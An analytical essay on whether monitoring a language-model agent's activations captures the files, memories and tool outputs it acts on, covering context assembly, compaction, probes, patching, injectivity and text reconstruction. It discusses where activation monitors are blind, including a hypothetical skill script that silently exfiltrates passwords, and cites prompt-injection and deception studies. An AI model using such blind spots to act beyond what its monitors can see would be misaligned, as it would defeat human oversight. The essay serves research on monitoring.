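# Whether reading a model's activations captures the external information it uses

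## How a language-model agent stores and reads information

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each entry in its vocabulary is to come next. A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools. Its output can open a file, run a command or search the web, and it receives the results as further input. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are examples.

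Agents keep much of their working information outside the network, in files, databases, program variables and notes saved from earlier work. This is called external state. Interpretability researchers study the network itself, mostly by examining the numbers it computes as it runs. One view is that this approach misses nothing, even when most of an agent's information is stored elsewhere, because external state can affect the model only by passing through the network, where researchers can read it. To judge this view, we need to know how text enters a model and where the information is stored until then.

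### Tokens, layers and activations

The network works on tokens, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes as integers that index into the model's vocabulary. A token typically stands for a short word or a fragment of a longer one. The network converts each token to a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them.

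Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, write out the arithmetic for the transformer, the standard design. Let $h_p^{(\ell)}$ be the vector at position $p$ as it enters layer $\ell$. Leaving out some rescaling, the layer computes

$$\hat h_p^{(\ell)} = h_p^{(\ell)} + \text{Attention}^{(\ell)}\big(h_1^{(\ell)},\dots,h_p^{(\ell)}\big)$$

$$h_p^{(\ell+1)} = \hat h_p^{(\ell)} + \text{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\hat h_p^{(\ell)}\big)$$

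Attention moves information between positions. The layer multiplies each position's vector by weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position $p$ with the keys at all positions up to $p$, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted values to the vector at $p$. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, then transforms each position's vector separately. So a file at positions 500 to 900 of the input can influence what comes after position 2,000 only through attention.

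The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the network multiplies the final position's vector by one more matrix to get a probability for every possible next token.

Activations are all the numbers that the network computes at each layer and token position: residual vectors, queries, keys, values and the MLP's intermediate results. Gemma 3-4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and 2,560 numbers in each residual vector, so an input of 10,000 tokens produces about 870 million numbers in the residual stream alone. Weights are the matrices that the network multiplies activations by. Training sets them, and they stay fixed during use.

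### One pass and one call

A forward pass (or just a pass) is one run of the input through the model's layers, and it yields one next token. A model call is one request to a model, and usually takes many passes. For a 300-token reply, the serving software runs about 300 passes, each time picking a token from the probabilities and adding it to the input for the next pass.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, put this as a recursion. With $S_k$ for the token sequence after $k$ steps, $\oplus$ for adding to the end, and $\mathcal{M}$ for a single pass together with the choice of token,

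$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

They treat $\mathcal{M}$ as a pure function, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Software usually picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, in which case $\mathcal{M}$ is a pure function only if the random seed counts as part of the input. The output of a call therefore depends on the input, the weights and the seed. Handling requests doesn't change the weights.

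On real hardware, two runs with the same seed sometimes diverge, because computers round their sums and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. These rounding differences don't carry useful information from a file or database into the computation.

The key-value cache avoids repeated computation. Each pass has the same input as the one before plus a single token, so the software keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens and does new computation only for the newest position. The cache looks like a more serious exception because it is easily mistaken for a memory inside the model with contents of its own.

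Everything in the key-value cache can be recomputed from the tokens and their positions. Keys and values come from the residual stream by fixed multiplications, with an added rotation for keys that encodes the token's position, and the residual stream comes from the tokens. Qasim and colleagues checked this by generating 30 tokens with and without the cache on six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters, always taking the most probable token. The outputs matched token for token. In 29 of Gemma 3-4B's 34 layers, each position attends only to a recent window of text, and the key depends on where the token falls within that window. Rebuilding the key in those layers also requires that position index, which adds no information about the world. These models are small by current standards, but the result follows from how transformers work and does not depend on size.

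Providers also keep caches between calls to reduce costs. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* page for its programming interface gives a default lifetime of five minutes and states that caching does not change the response. Nobody therefore has to save activations during a call, because anyone with the weights and the call's exact tokens can regenerate them later, up to rounding, by running the tokens through the model again.

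### The agent loop

The network retains nothing from a call after it ends. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* page for Claude Code gives this as the reason Claude Code re-sends the full context with every request. The context is the set of tokens that the model can read in a given call. The scaffold is the part of an agent that assembles the context, runs the tools and stores the memory. It is an ordinary program around the model, and Bolin calls it the "harness".

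Bolin describes how Codex handles a user's request to add an architecture diagram to README.md. The scaffold builds a list that starts with general instructions and tool definitions. It then adds which folders the agent may write to, the user's standing instructions, the current folder and the type of command line, and puts the user's request at the end. The list becomes one sequence of tokens, and the first model call begins.

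The model's reply contains some reasoning and a tool call, a short structured piece of text naming a tool (here the command line) and the command to run (`cat README.md`, which prints the file). Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The scaffold recognises the tool call, runs the command, and appends both the call and the printed text to the list. Then it sends the whole list again in a second model call.

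A forward pass first processes the contents of README.md during this second call. Until then the file was external state, and no activation depended on its contents. The scaffold has now read it back, meaning it has placed external state into the context so that a pass processes it. The loop repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model produces an ordinary message instead of another tool call. If the user replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed, the scaffold appends that reply and sends everything again. The full sequence of calls, actions and observations in one task is a trajectory.

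The text the scaffold appended is a copy. Anthropic notes that if somebody edits a source file after Claude Code has read it, the version already in the conversation doesn't change. The file on disk can then differ from the copy in the context, and the model's next pass uses the copy.

### What else goes into the context

Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session in which Claude Code fixes a login bug, with representative token counts. A session is a stretch of work that starts with a fresh context. About 7,850 tokens load before the user types anything. These include a 4,200-token system prompt of core instructions that the user never sees, a 1,800-token file of project conventions, and a 680-token memory file of notes the agent saved during earlier sessions. The user's request adds 45 tokens. Reading four source files then adds 6,900, and the output of the test suite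 adds 1,200.

The memory file is an example of persistent memory, which consists of records written in one session and available to later ones. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the file at startup, whichever comes first, and leaves the rest on disk. In the design built in *Context engineering* (He, 2026), the model instead issues tool calls to view, create or edit memory files, and the developer's code stores them. The notes reach the model as text in the context, as README.md did.

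Many applications search a document collection before calling the model, using numerical representations of meaning to find relevant passages, and paste the best matches into the prompt. Increasingly, agents instead hold only file paths, saved queries or links and fetch the material when a step requires it, which Anthropic calls a "just in time" approach. Such an agent can run commands that print a few lines of a very large dataset, so the rest never enters the context.

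Much other information also stays out of the main agent's context. In the login-bug session, a formatting program tidies the code after each edit, and its ordinary printed output goes to a debug log that the model does not receive. The main agent also hands a question to a subagent, which is a separate run of the model with its own context. The subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and sends back a 420-token answer. The activations for those 6,100 tokens occur in the subagent's calls, so a researcher looking only at the main agent's calls would miss them.

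An agent's context can also fill up. The one in Anthropic's simulation holds 200,000 tokens, and the eight review articles that He's research agent has to read come to about 329,000. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces earlier context with a shorter summary. In Claude Code, the scaffold sends the model a separate request containing the history and an instruction to summarise it, then starts the next call from the summary. In Anthropic's simulation, compaction shrinks roughly 14,400 tokens of conversation to about 1,700 and removes the exact code that the agent read earlier. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes an option to keep the most recent turns word for word, which reduces the loss. A lighter method replaces old tool results with a short placeholder and keeps a record of the call. In Anthropic's *Context editing*, the server does this before the prompt reaches the model,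 so the developer's log can contain text that the model's latest passes never processed.

The summary isn't always readable, either. OpenAI's compaction returns an encrypted item that is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", and the developer sends it back with the next request. An outsider with a complete log of an agent's requests still couldn't read that part of its context.

Compaction happens outside the model, so the model has no information about it unless the scaffold supplies some. In *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*, Waites (2026) set the threshold to zero so that a single message triggered compaction, then asked the agent whether it had been through one. The agent answered no. It described the summary in its context accurately, but said it was a briefing that the system provides at the start of a conversation. Waites then added one line to the context giving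 the number of compactions so far, and the same model with the same prompts answered correctly. This is a single anecdote, but the result is unsurprising given the mechanism.

### Tools for reading activations

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether a retrieved document contains a hidden instruction. To build one, a researcher runs the model on many labelled texts, records the activation vector $h$ at a chosen layer and position, and fits a vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ gives the probability of the label, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe does well on texts that it was not fitted to, the property can be recovered from $h$. This shows only that $h$ correlates with the property, and the rest of the network may not use that information.

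A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, $h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$, with most of the $f_i$ at zero. These directions are called features, and researchers try to name the concept each one tracks by looking at the texts on which it is active. Features found this way are correlational too, until someone changes one and observes the effect on the output. They also depend on the training data. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues warn in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* that an autoencoder trained without data from agents may miss concepts such as tool selection or goal tracking.

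Activation patching tests whether particular activations have a causal effect on a model's output. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, say one with a document intact and one with it scrambled, and saves the activations from the intact run. The researcher then reruns the scrambled input, replacing the activations at a chosen layer and position with the saved ones. If the output moves towards that of the intact run, the saved activations carried something that the output depended on, at least for that pair of inputs.

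Aghzal and colleagues used both kinds of evidence on a web-browsing agent built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They gave the agent a list of the valid actions on each page, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. The activations of attention heads in layer 22 differed most between valid and invented actions, which is correlational evidence. For causal evidence, they used patching: after corrupting the input, they restored the clean activations for the action list at layer 27. This recovered up to 0.36 of probability, compared with less than 0.02 for the task description. The list therefore influenced the agent's choice, but they could not identify which entries were responsible.

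## The argument that everything passes through the model

The argument for reading activations is that every file, search result or stored memory is external only until it enters the model's context, after which its effect can be detected in the activations. For example, patching could detect the effect of one web agent's list of valid actions once the scaffold had pasted the list into the context.

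The argument needs five premises:

1. The output of a model call depends only on the input, the weights and the random seed.
2. External state affects the model's action only through tokens that the model reads.
3. The activations encode those tokens.
4. Our tools can recover what matters from the activations.
5. The model's actions settle what the whole system does.

If all five hold, someone who reads the activations has captured the external information behind whatever the agent did.

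This list is a reconstruction. The authors below each defend or rely on part of it, but none argues for all five premises. Premises 1 and 2 are claims about software that anyone with the code can check. Premise 3 is a mathematical question about transformers, and premise 4 depends on how good the tools are at the time. Premise 5 concerns the rest of the system, so research on the network alone can't support it.

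### Who defends it or relies on it

Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, gave an early defence of white-box access, the ability to inspect and change a model's internals. The essay contrasts brain scans, which give only coarse readings of a person's neurons, with the "full read-write access" that developers have to a neural network. But its argument is about training. Gradient descent, the standard training method, works out how to adjust every weight to improve the network's performance, without anyone having to understand the network. Belrose argues that training would therefore almost surely make a secret plan to kill people less likely. Someone monitoring a finished agent, however, has to know which numbers to look at and what they mean, so full access makes premise 4 possible but doesn't establish it.

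Belrose and Quintin Pope later made a broader case in the essay "AI is easy to control", which Byrnes (2023) disputed in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Part of the dispute was about inputs. Byrnes pointed out that a person can work out something important about string theory while lying in bed and staring into space. If a future AI can do the same, controlling its inputs may not give developers much control over it. Belrose replied in the comments that full control of the inputs still matters a lot, and that developers can also cut the reasoning short or return the AI to an earlier state.

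The argument about activations requires a weaker claim than the one Belrose makes here. An agent that browses the web reads text written by strangers, so its developers don't control its inputs in the ordinary sense. But the developers can record every token and use the weights to recompute every activation, however long the agent reasons. Byrnes's objection is stronger against premise 4, since longer reasoning leaves more to interpret. Byrnes also wrote that an intuitively satisfying explanation of why a model output "apple" rather than "banana" might take decades of work.

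*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by researchers at the safety research organisation FAR.AI, comes closer to the argument. It argues that if a model is deceptive, "this fact is represented somewhere in its internal computations", because a model must keep track of the truth to lie consistently. The paper allows that a model could learn to answer "No" by reflex when asked whether it is misaligned, and that a linear probe recovers only what the network represents linearly. Its claim is also about the model's own deception, so it doesn't show that the contents of a file are equally easy to find in its activations.

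Other researchers rely on the argument without defending it. The monitor in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reads the model's state "immediately before each action", which makes sense if everything relevant to the action has reached the model by then. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, study instructions that attackers hide in emails and web pages. They say an attack using these instructions "succeeds only if the LLM acts on them", which is true of this kind of attack because it targets the model. OpenAI uses classifiers with two of its GPT-5.6 models to read activations in sensitive domains, and these classifiers can intervene.

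None of these systems depends on the whole argument being true. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a safeguard that combines activation probes with separate classifiers outside the model. The combination performs better than the probes alone, so the probes did not recover everything that mattered.

### The function that decides what the model reads

Premise 2 leaves open which tokens the model reads. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, have a convenient way to write this down. They separate the complete sequence of tokens so far, $s_t$, from the context that the model sees before choosing the next token, $\Pi(s_t)$. With $g$ for the model, this adds $\Pi$ to the recursion given earlier:

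$$s_{t+1} = s_t \oplus g(\Pi(s_t))$$

The new token always joins the complete sequence, and $\Pi$ controls only what the model reads. If $\Pi$ returns its input unchanged, the model reads everything it has written, as in ordinary step-by-step reasoning. $\Pi$ can also be a sliding window, a document search or compaction.

The paper is about models that open a separate context for each subproblem. One of its examples is $\text{add}(\text{square}(\text{double}(2)), 1)$, with arithmetic modulo 10. When the model reaches $\text{double}(2)$, it reads only that subproblem. It returns 4 to the context that called it, the squaring step turns 4 into 6 (16 modulo 10), and the final answer is 7. Any working the model wrote while doubling stays in the complete sequence, but $\Pi$ hides it from the other contexts.

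Yang and colleagues also require that $\Pi(\Pi(s)) = \Pi(s)$, so that applying the function a second time changes nothing. A sliding window meets this condition, because the last 1,000 tokens of the last 1,000 tokens are the same tokens. Compaction meets it if the summary is short enough not to trigger another compaction. With the compaction threshold at zero, as in Waites's test, the software would summarise the summary.

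Their $\Pi$ takes only the token sequence as input. An agent's context also draws on files, databases and stored memories, so the argument needs a version with a second input. Writing $M$ for external state, the context is

$$x = \Pi(M, s)$$

In practice, $\Pi$ is the scaffold code that assembles the context. Waites's example program compacts the history only when the input passes 150,000 tokens. The user or the agent can also pin a document so that the software keeps it word for word.

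Waites imagines a user who tells a chatbot about a gambling problem and then talks about sports for four hours. The summary keeps the sports but omits the gambling problem, and the chatbot then gives betting tips. The disclosure is still in the log, but a probe on the later calls couldn't detect it because $\Pi$ removed it before those calls began. The example is consistent with the argument, because the failure was that the later calls didn't use the disclosure.

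### The independence result

The rest of an agent's step takes three more equations:

$$h = f(x), \qquad a = \sigma(h, r), \qquad M' = E(M, a)$$

Here $f$ is the network with its fixed weights, $h$ is the activations, $a$ is the action, $\sigma$ is the rule for picking tokens, and $r$ is the random bits that rule uses. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, separates the rule and the random bits from the network in the same way. The environment $E$ takes the current external state and the action and produces the next external state. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, use an equation of the same form for the environment, but their $h$ is the agent's history.

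It follows that

$$P(a \mid h, M) = P(a \mid h)$$

The action is independent of external state given the activations. Once $h$ is fixed, only the random bits can still change the action, and those don't depend on what is in the files. Someone who had all the activations couldn't predict the action any better by also reading the files.

What $h$ must include depends on the length of the action. For one token, the final layer's vector at the last position is enough. A command such as `cat README.md` takes several tokens, and the later forward passes also use the cached keys and values, so $h$ must include those too. A probe usually reads one vector from a middle layer. Information from a file can bypass that vector, because it can reach later layers from other positions through attention. The result therefore holds for the full set of activations, but not necessarily for the vector that a single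 probe reads.

The equations also limit what activations can add. Let $I$ be mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Each step in the chain from $M$ to $x$ to $h$ to $a$ can lose information about $M$ but can't create any, so

$$I(M; a) \le I(M; h) \le I(M; x)$$

The second inequality is a problem for defenders of white-box methods. It means the activations can't hold more information about a file than the context did, and anyone with the log can read the context.

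Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, measured how much monitors gain from reading the original activations. They asked models questions with two possible answers, once neutrally and once with a nudge, such as a hint from the user or an instruction planted in a tool result. Monitors then had to detect whether the nudge had changed the answer. Some monitors read activations from the original run. Others read activations from the same model when it was given a paraphrase, the same words in a different chat format, or the same conversation with an extra system prompt.

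The monitors kept most of their performance after the change. On AUROC, a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the monitor for Qwen3-14B got 0.96 with the original activations, 0.95 with the reformatted text and 0.88 with the paraphrase. Across all the models and tasks, the original activations beat the best alternative by at most 0.014. They helped more when paraphrasing the input changed the model's behaviour, which is where one would expect the exact computation to matter. All of these monitors used the same model's activations, so the experiment shows that the original ones are largely replaceable if you have the text, but not that reading activations is pointless.

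Activations can also make information easier to extract, which mutual information doesn't measure. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) tests monitors that stop an agent's run early when it is likely to fail. With Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, a simulated online shop, an activation probe saved 4.2 times as much as a monitor that used only a few simple features of the agent's behaviour. Adding those features to the probe gave no further gain. However, a strong language model reading the whole log would be harder to beat than a monitor limited to those features.

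The independence result can fail when ordinary serving software blocks certain tokens, for example to force the output into a valid format. The blocking happens after the network has computed its scores, so Boman counts it as part of the rule $\sigma$. If the list of blocked tokens comes from external state, the action can depend on that state even when the activations are identical. If Aghzal and colleagues had blocked every action that wasn't on the web page's list, the page would have influenced the agent's choice even without affecting the network's scores. Logging the blocked tokens and counting them as part of the input fixes this problem.

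Stored state can also affect what the system does after the model has acted. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, notes that an agent's memory can supply "statistics that influence protocol routing", meaning the choice of channel for a request. For example, a scaffold might count the failures of two search services and send each query to the more reliable one. The model never reads the counts and writes the same query whichever service receives it. The independence result still holds because the model's action is the same, but the example casts doubt on premise 5.

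### Running a script that the model has not read

Agents already run code they haven't read. Many use skills, which Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes as organised folders of instructions, scripts and resources that agents can find and load. According to Google Cloud's *Agent skills*, an agent can run these scripts "without the code itself taking up space in the context window". Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* likewise says code has the advantage that it needn't always be in context.

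Suppose a skill's instructions tell the agent to clean up a project folder by running `tidy.py`. In world A, the script deletes temporary files. In world B, it deletes the same files and also copies the user's passwords to a stranger's server. The instructions are the same in both worlds, and the agent doesn't open the script. With the same random seed,

$$x_A = x_B, \qquad h_A = h_B, \qquad a_A = a_B, \qquad E(M_A, a_A) \ne E(M_B, a_B)$$

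The activations are identical in both worlds and the agent issues the same command, but the passwords leak only in world B. If half of all such scripts were malicious, even a monitor that read every activation perfectly would do no better than chance at telling the worlds apart, because the difference between them isn't in the activations.

If the script prints "Done" in both worlds, the next call's context is also the same, and the activations can stay identical for the rest of the task. If the script also prints a network error in world B, the scaffold adds that line to the context and the activations in the next call will differ, but the passwords may be gone by then.

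A defender can reply that the model did the same thing in both worlds. It ran code it hadn't checked, and a monitor might detect that it was taking a risk. I(M; h) is zero for the script's contents, but judging the model's intentions doesn't require knowing those contents. This is a good reply for that purpose, but it gives up premise 5 and therefore the claim that reading the activations captures what the system did.

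The scaffold could instead make the agent print the script before running it. The code would then be in the context, and the argument would apply again. But scripts can call other scripts or download code while running, so printing one file may still leave some of the code outside the context. An ordinary security scan of the files could also catch the malicious version without using activations.

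### Four meanings of "captures"

People who say that activations capture external information can mean at least four things, and the premises support them to different degrees.

| Meaning | What it claims | Premises needed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | The information could in principle be worked out from the activations | 3, plus 2 to ensure that everything the model acts on has entered the context | The scaffold leaves the information out of the context |
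| Decodable | An existing tool recovers it in new cases | 3 and 4 | The network encodes it in a form the tool can't read |
| Used | Changing it inside the network would change the action | 1 to 3, plus 4 for causal tools such as patching | A probe detects a warning sign that has no effect on the action |
| Sufficient | The activations are enough to explain the outcome | All five | The agent runs an unread script |

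The case for presence is the strongest. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) calls stored activations a "functionally lossless copy" of the user's input, citing a proof that different inputs almost surely produce different activations. But presence guarantees very little. Boman gives the example of counting a letter in a word. Models read tokens rather than letters, but the vocabulary is finite, so a table could list how often the letter occurs in each token, and adding up the entries for the word's tokens would give the exact count. The tokens therefore contain the answer, but this doesn't show that a trained network does anything like this lookup or that a probe could find the result.

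Dong and colleagues show that information can be decodable from a model's activations without reliably guiding what the model does. They trained linear probes to detect whether the latest tool result contained an attacker's instruction. Across eight open models, the best probes achieved AUROC scores between 0.934 and 0.979, even with attacks, tasks and system prompts that were absent from training. Yet in difficult settings, attacks on one of these models, Qwen3.5-27B, still succeeded 34.6% of the time. When the researchers used software to insert a short piece of cautionary reasoning at the start of the model's reply whenever the probe detected an attack, the success rate fell to zero, so the model was evidently able to resist the attacks.

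Premises 1 to 3 imply that if a file changed the action, the effect went through the activations, but they don't imply which of the many decodable facts about the file changed the action. Finding that out requires patching or a similar intervention.

Sufficiency is the meaning that matters most for predicting harm, and it needs the most from outside the network. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) treats an internal sign of reward hacking, which is gaming the measure of success, as one input to a prediction of risk. The quantity it estimates is

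$$P(y_{t+1} = 1 \mid z_t, c_t)$$

where $y_{t+1}$ records whether the agent's next action is risky, $z_t$ contains the internal signals, and $c_t$ describes the situation, such as the actions available. The same internal signal can be harmless in one environment and dangerous in another. To predict the leak in world B, $c_t$ would have to include the contents of `tidy.py`, and someone would have to get those from the disk.

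## Whether activations preserve the text a model reads

Premise 3 is that activations encode the tokens a model reads. This isn't obvious, because several parts of a transformer individually discard information. Attention replaces many vectors with a weighted average, and different sets of vectors can have the same average. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step, gives almost the same result for a vector and for that vector doubled. A network made of such parts might turn two different files into the same activations, and then no tool could use those activations to identify which file the agent had read.

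Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, this almost never happens.

### The theorem and its proof

Let $v(s;\theta)$ be the final layer's vector at the last position, where $s$ is the input and $\theta$ is all the weights. Suppose the weights start as a random draw from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, so that no single value has positive probability. Suppose training then takes any finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. With probability one, for all inputs up to a fixed maximum length,

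$$s \ne s' \implies v(s;\theta) \ne v(s';\theta)$$

A function with this property is called injective, and two inputs that shared a vector would be called a collision. The network computes the last vector from the full set of activations at any earlier layer, so those full sets must also differ between inputs.

The proof relies on smoothness. A transformer consists of multiplications, exponentials, square roots and similar operations, all of which are real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes them exactly around every point. Combining such functions gives another one. Now take two different inputs and measure how far apart their vectors are:

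$$D(\theta) = \|v(s;\theta) - v(s';\theta)\|^2$$

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane. So one choice of weights that separates the two inputs is enough to show that the set of weights where they collide has no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct such weights by hand. If the inputs differ in their last token, the construction switches off the layers, so the last vector is just that token's embedding plus its position embedding. If the inputs differ earlier, it sets one attention head to attend almost entirely to the first mismatch and copy its token. Randomly drawn weights therefore separate the two inputs with probability one. The number of possible inputs is finite, so this holds for all pairs at once.

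Training has zero probability of moving the weights into the colliding set. Each gradient descent step is a real-analytic function of the weights and is locally invertible almost everywhere, so it can stretch or bend a region of weight space but can't flatten it into a set with no volume. The weights therefore still have a density after every step, whichever training examples the developers use.

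Some assumptions are easy to meet. Nikolaou and colleagues checked the MLP functions in 18 model families, including Llama-3, Qwen-3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that all were real-analytic. The exceptions they constructed are artificial, such as giving two vocabulary entries identical embeddings. The assumptions about training are harder to meet. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the argument to the Adam optimiser, but notes that the guarantee doesn't cover gradient clipping or low-precision training. Developers of large models commonly use both, so the evidence for those models is mostly experimental.

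### Collisions and rounding

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in six models by sampling 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code and comparing the last vectors of every pair. They found none in about 5 billion comparisons per model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last, against a collision threshold of 0.000001. They inspected the closest pairs by hand and found mostly code snippets that differed only in blank lines at the end. They also added every possible next token to each of the ten closest prompts, which gave more than 343 billion pairs for Gemma 3-1B, and again found no collisions.

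In another test, each of 10,000 different Wikipedia passages was followed by the same sentence about a quick brown fox jumping over the lazy dog, cut off before "dog". The next word was always "dog", yet any two of the final vectors in Llama-3.1-8B were at least 6.2 apart. So the final vector kept traces of the passage even though the passage had no bearing on the next word.

The theorem assumes real numbers with unlimited digits, but computers round. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* that rounding can make different sequences indistinguishable. They compared a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. As the sequence grows, the final vectors of the two versions get arbitrarily close, provided that the effect of position fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, the difference was near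 the limit of machine precision after about 50 repeated digits. Varying the digits delayed the effect, and adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

These results are compatible because the theorem rules out exact equality but doesn't guarantee a minimum distance. Long runs of one token are rare in ordinary prose, but an agent could easily encounter them in a data file full of zeros.

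Rounding weakens the argument less than it might seem. If two inputs round to the same final vector, the model gives the same probabilities for the next token, so the difference between the inputs can't affect that token. The difference could still affect later tokens through the keys and values at other positions, but a researcher who keeps the activations at every position has those too. That researcher can also tell a string of 51 ones from a string of 50, because the longer string leaves one more vector.

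Companies often store models in fewer bits to save memory, which makes rounding coarser. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after reducing the weights of several models to 4 or 8 bits. Von Strauss rounded the activations of Llama-3 and Qwen models, and found no collisions at 8 bits but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. This makes sense because rounding the weights produces a slightly different network whose activations still have many digits, while rounding the activations merges nearby vectors directly.

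The evidence on longer inputs is mixed. In GPT-2, the smallest distance between vectors rose with length and then levelled off. Von Strauss found that for the hardest pairs, the distance per differing token shrinks as the context grows. Both findings can be true, since longer inputs may differ in more tokens. Both come from inputs far shorter than the 200,000 tokens an agent's context can hold.

### Rebuilding the text with SIPIT

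Injectivity means that only one text could have produced the activations, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find that text. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore built SIPIT (Sequential Inverse Prompt via Iterative updates), an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input from the model's weights and the vectors at every position in one layer.

SIPIT exploits the fact that attention only looks backwards. The vector at position 1 depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries a candidate token, runs the model on it and compares the result with the recorded vector. When they match, it keeps that token and moves to position 2. At position $t$, with $\pi$ for the text recovered so far and $h_t^{\text{rec}}$ for the recorded vector, it accepts token $u$ if

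$$\|h_t(\pi \oplus u) - h_t^{\text{rec}}\| \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small allowance for error. Recovery is exact as long as the allowance covers the errors in the recorded vectors and is less than half the smallest distance between candidates.

For a text of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $|V|$ entries, this takes at most $T|V|$ trials. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, a 20-token prompt could take about a million trials. SIPIT usually needs far fewer because it uses gradients to decide which token to try next. At each step, it adjusts an artificial embedding to bring the result closer to the recorded vector, then tests the nearest untried token.

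SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2 Small's activations, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour. SIPIT also made no errors on 10-token prompts with 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, trying less than 0.22% of the vocabulary per position on average.

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tried a variant that finishes optimising the artificial embedding before picking a real token. On 10-token web prompts with GPT-2 Small, the standard version recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly. Doubling the optimisation steps and checking up to 10,000 candidate tokens instead of 2,000 raised this to 97.5%. A version that used less compute recovered 35% on web text and 10% on Wikipedia.

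Most of the failures were on common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours, while the method recovered content words almost perfectly. SIPIT scored 100% on a set of 100 prompts where this method made mistakes, so the activations contained the information and this method's search failed to find it. Its mistakes are also detectable, because a wrong token fails to reproduce the recorded vector, and by the end of a prompt the accumulated error is about ten orders of magnitude larger than in a correct recovery.

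### One vector or one for every position

The theorem concerns a single vector, but SIPIT uses a vector for every position. Nikolaou and colleagues leave recovering the text from a single vector to future work.

In practice, text is much easier to recover from the vectors at every position than from the last position's vector alone. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell trained a decoder on 500,000 pairs of GPT-2 vectors and the texts that produced them. Given only the last position's vector, it got 7.8% of tokens right and never recovered a whole text. A version that received the vectors at every position recovered 94% of 32-token texts exactly. A better decoder might recover more from the single vector, so the failure doesn't prove that the information was missing.

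For long inputs, however, a single vector can't distinguish all possible texts. Each residual vector in Gemma 3-4B has 2,560 numbers. At 16 bits each, that allows at most $2^{40{,}960}$ different vectors. The vocabulary has about $2^{18}$ entries, so there are about $2^{18n}$ possible inputs of $n$ tokens. Once $n$ exceeds 2,275, there are more inputs than vectors, so some inputs must share a vector. Agents often read far more tokens than that. But real text is much more predictable than random tokens, so collisions between realistic documents could remain rare well beyond that length.

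Keeping the activations at every position avoids this limit, because each additional token adds a vector that only has to identify that token given the text before it. Premise 3 is therefore well supported for the full set of activations, but less well supported for the single vector that a typical probe reads.

### Why preserving the text proves so little

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the theorem from the last vector to the model's output probabilities. The proof is nearly the same and needs only one choice of weights for which two different inputs still give different results after the final conversion to probabilities. The same caveats about rounding apply.

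In theory, the probabilities for a single next token identify the whole input, even if it is a 400-page manual. But these probabilities don't explain how the model used the manual. Of the four meanings of "captures", injectivity establishes only presence, meaning that the information is there.

Recovering a prompt from a model's outputs is also much harder in practice. According to *PTP* (2026), a method that uses ordinary text outputs needs several responses to the same hidden prompt, and mostly finds prompts with a similar meaning rather than the exact words.

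Injectivity also holds before training, so a network with random weights preserves its input even though it can't answer a question about it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show how this can mislead researchers who test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. In the common test they studied, researchers learn a map from activations to the algorithm's variables, replace the part that stands for one variable with its value from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

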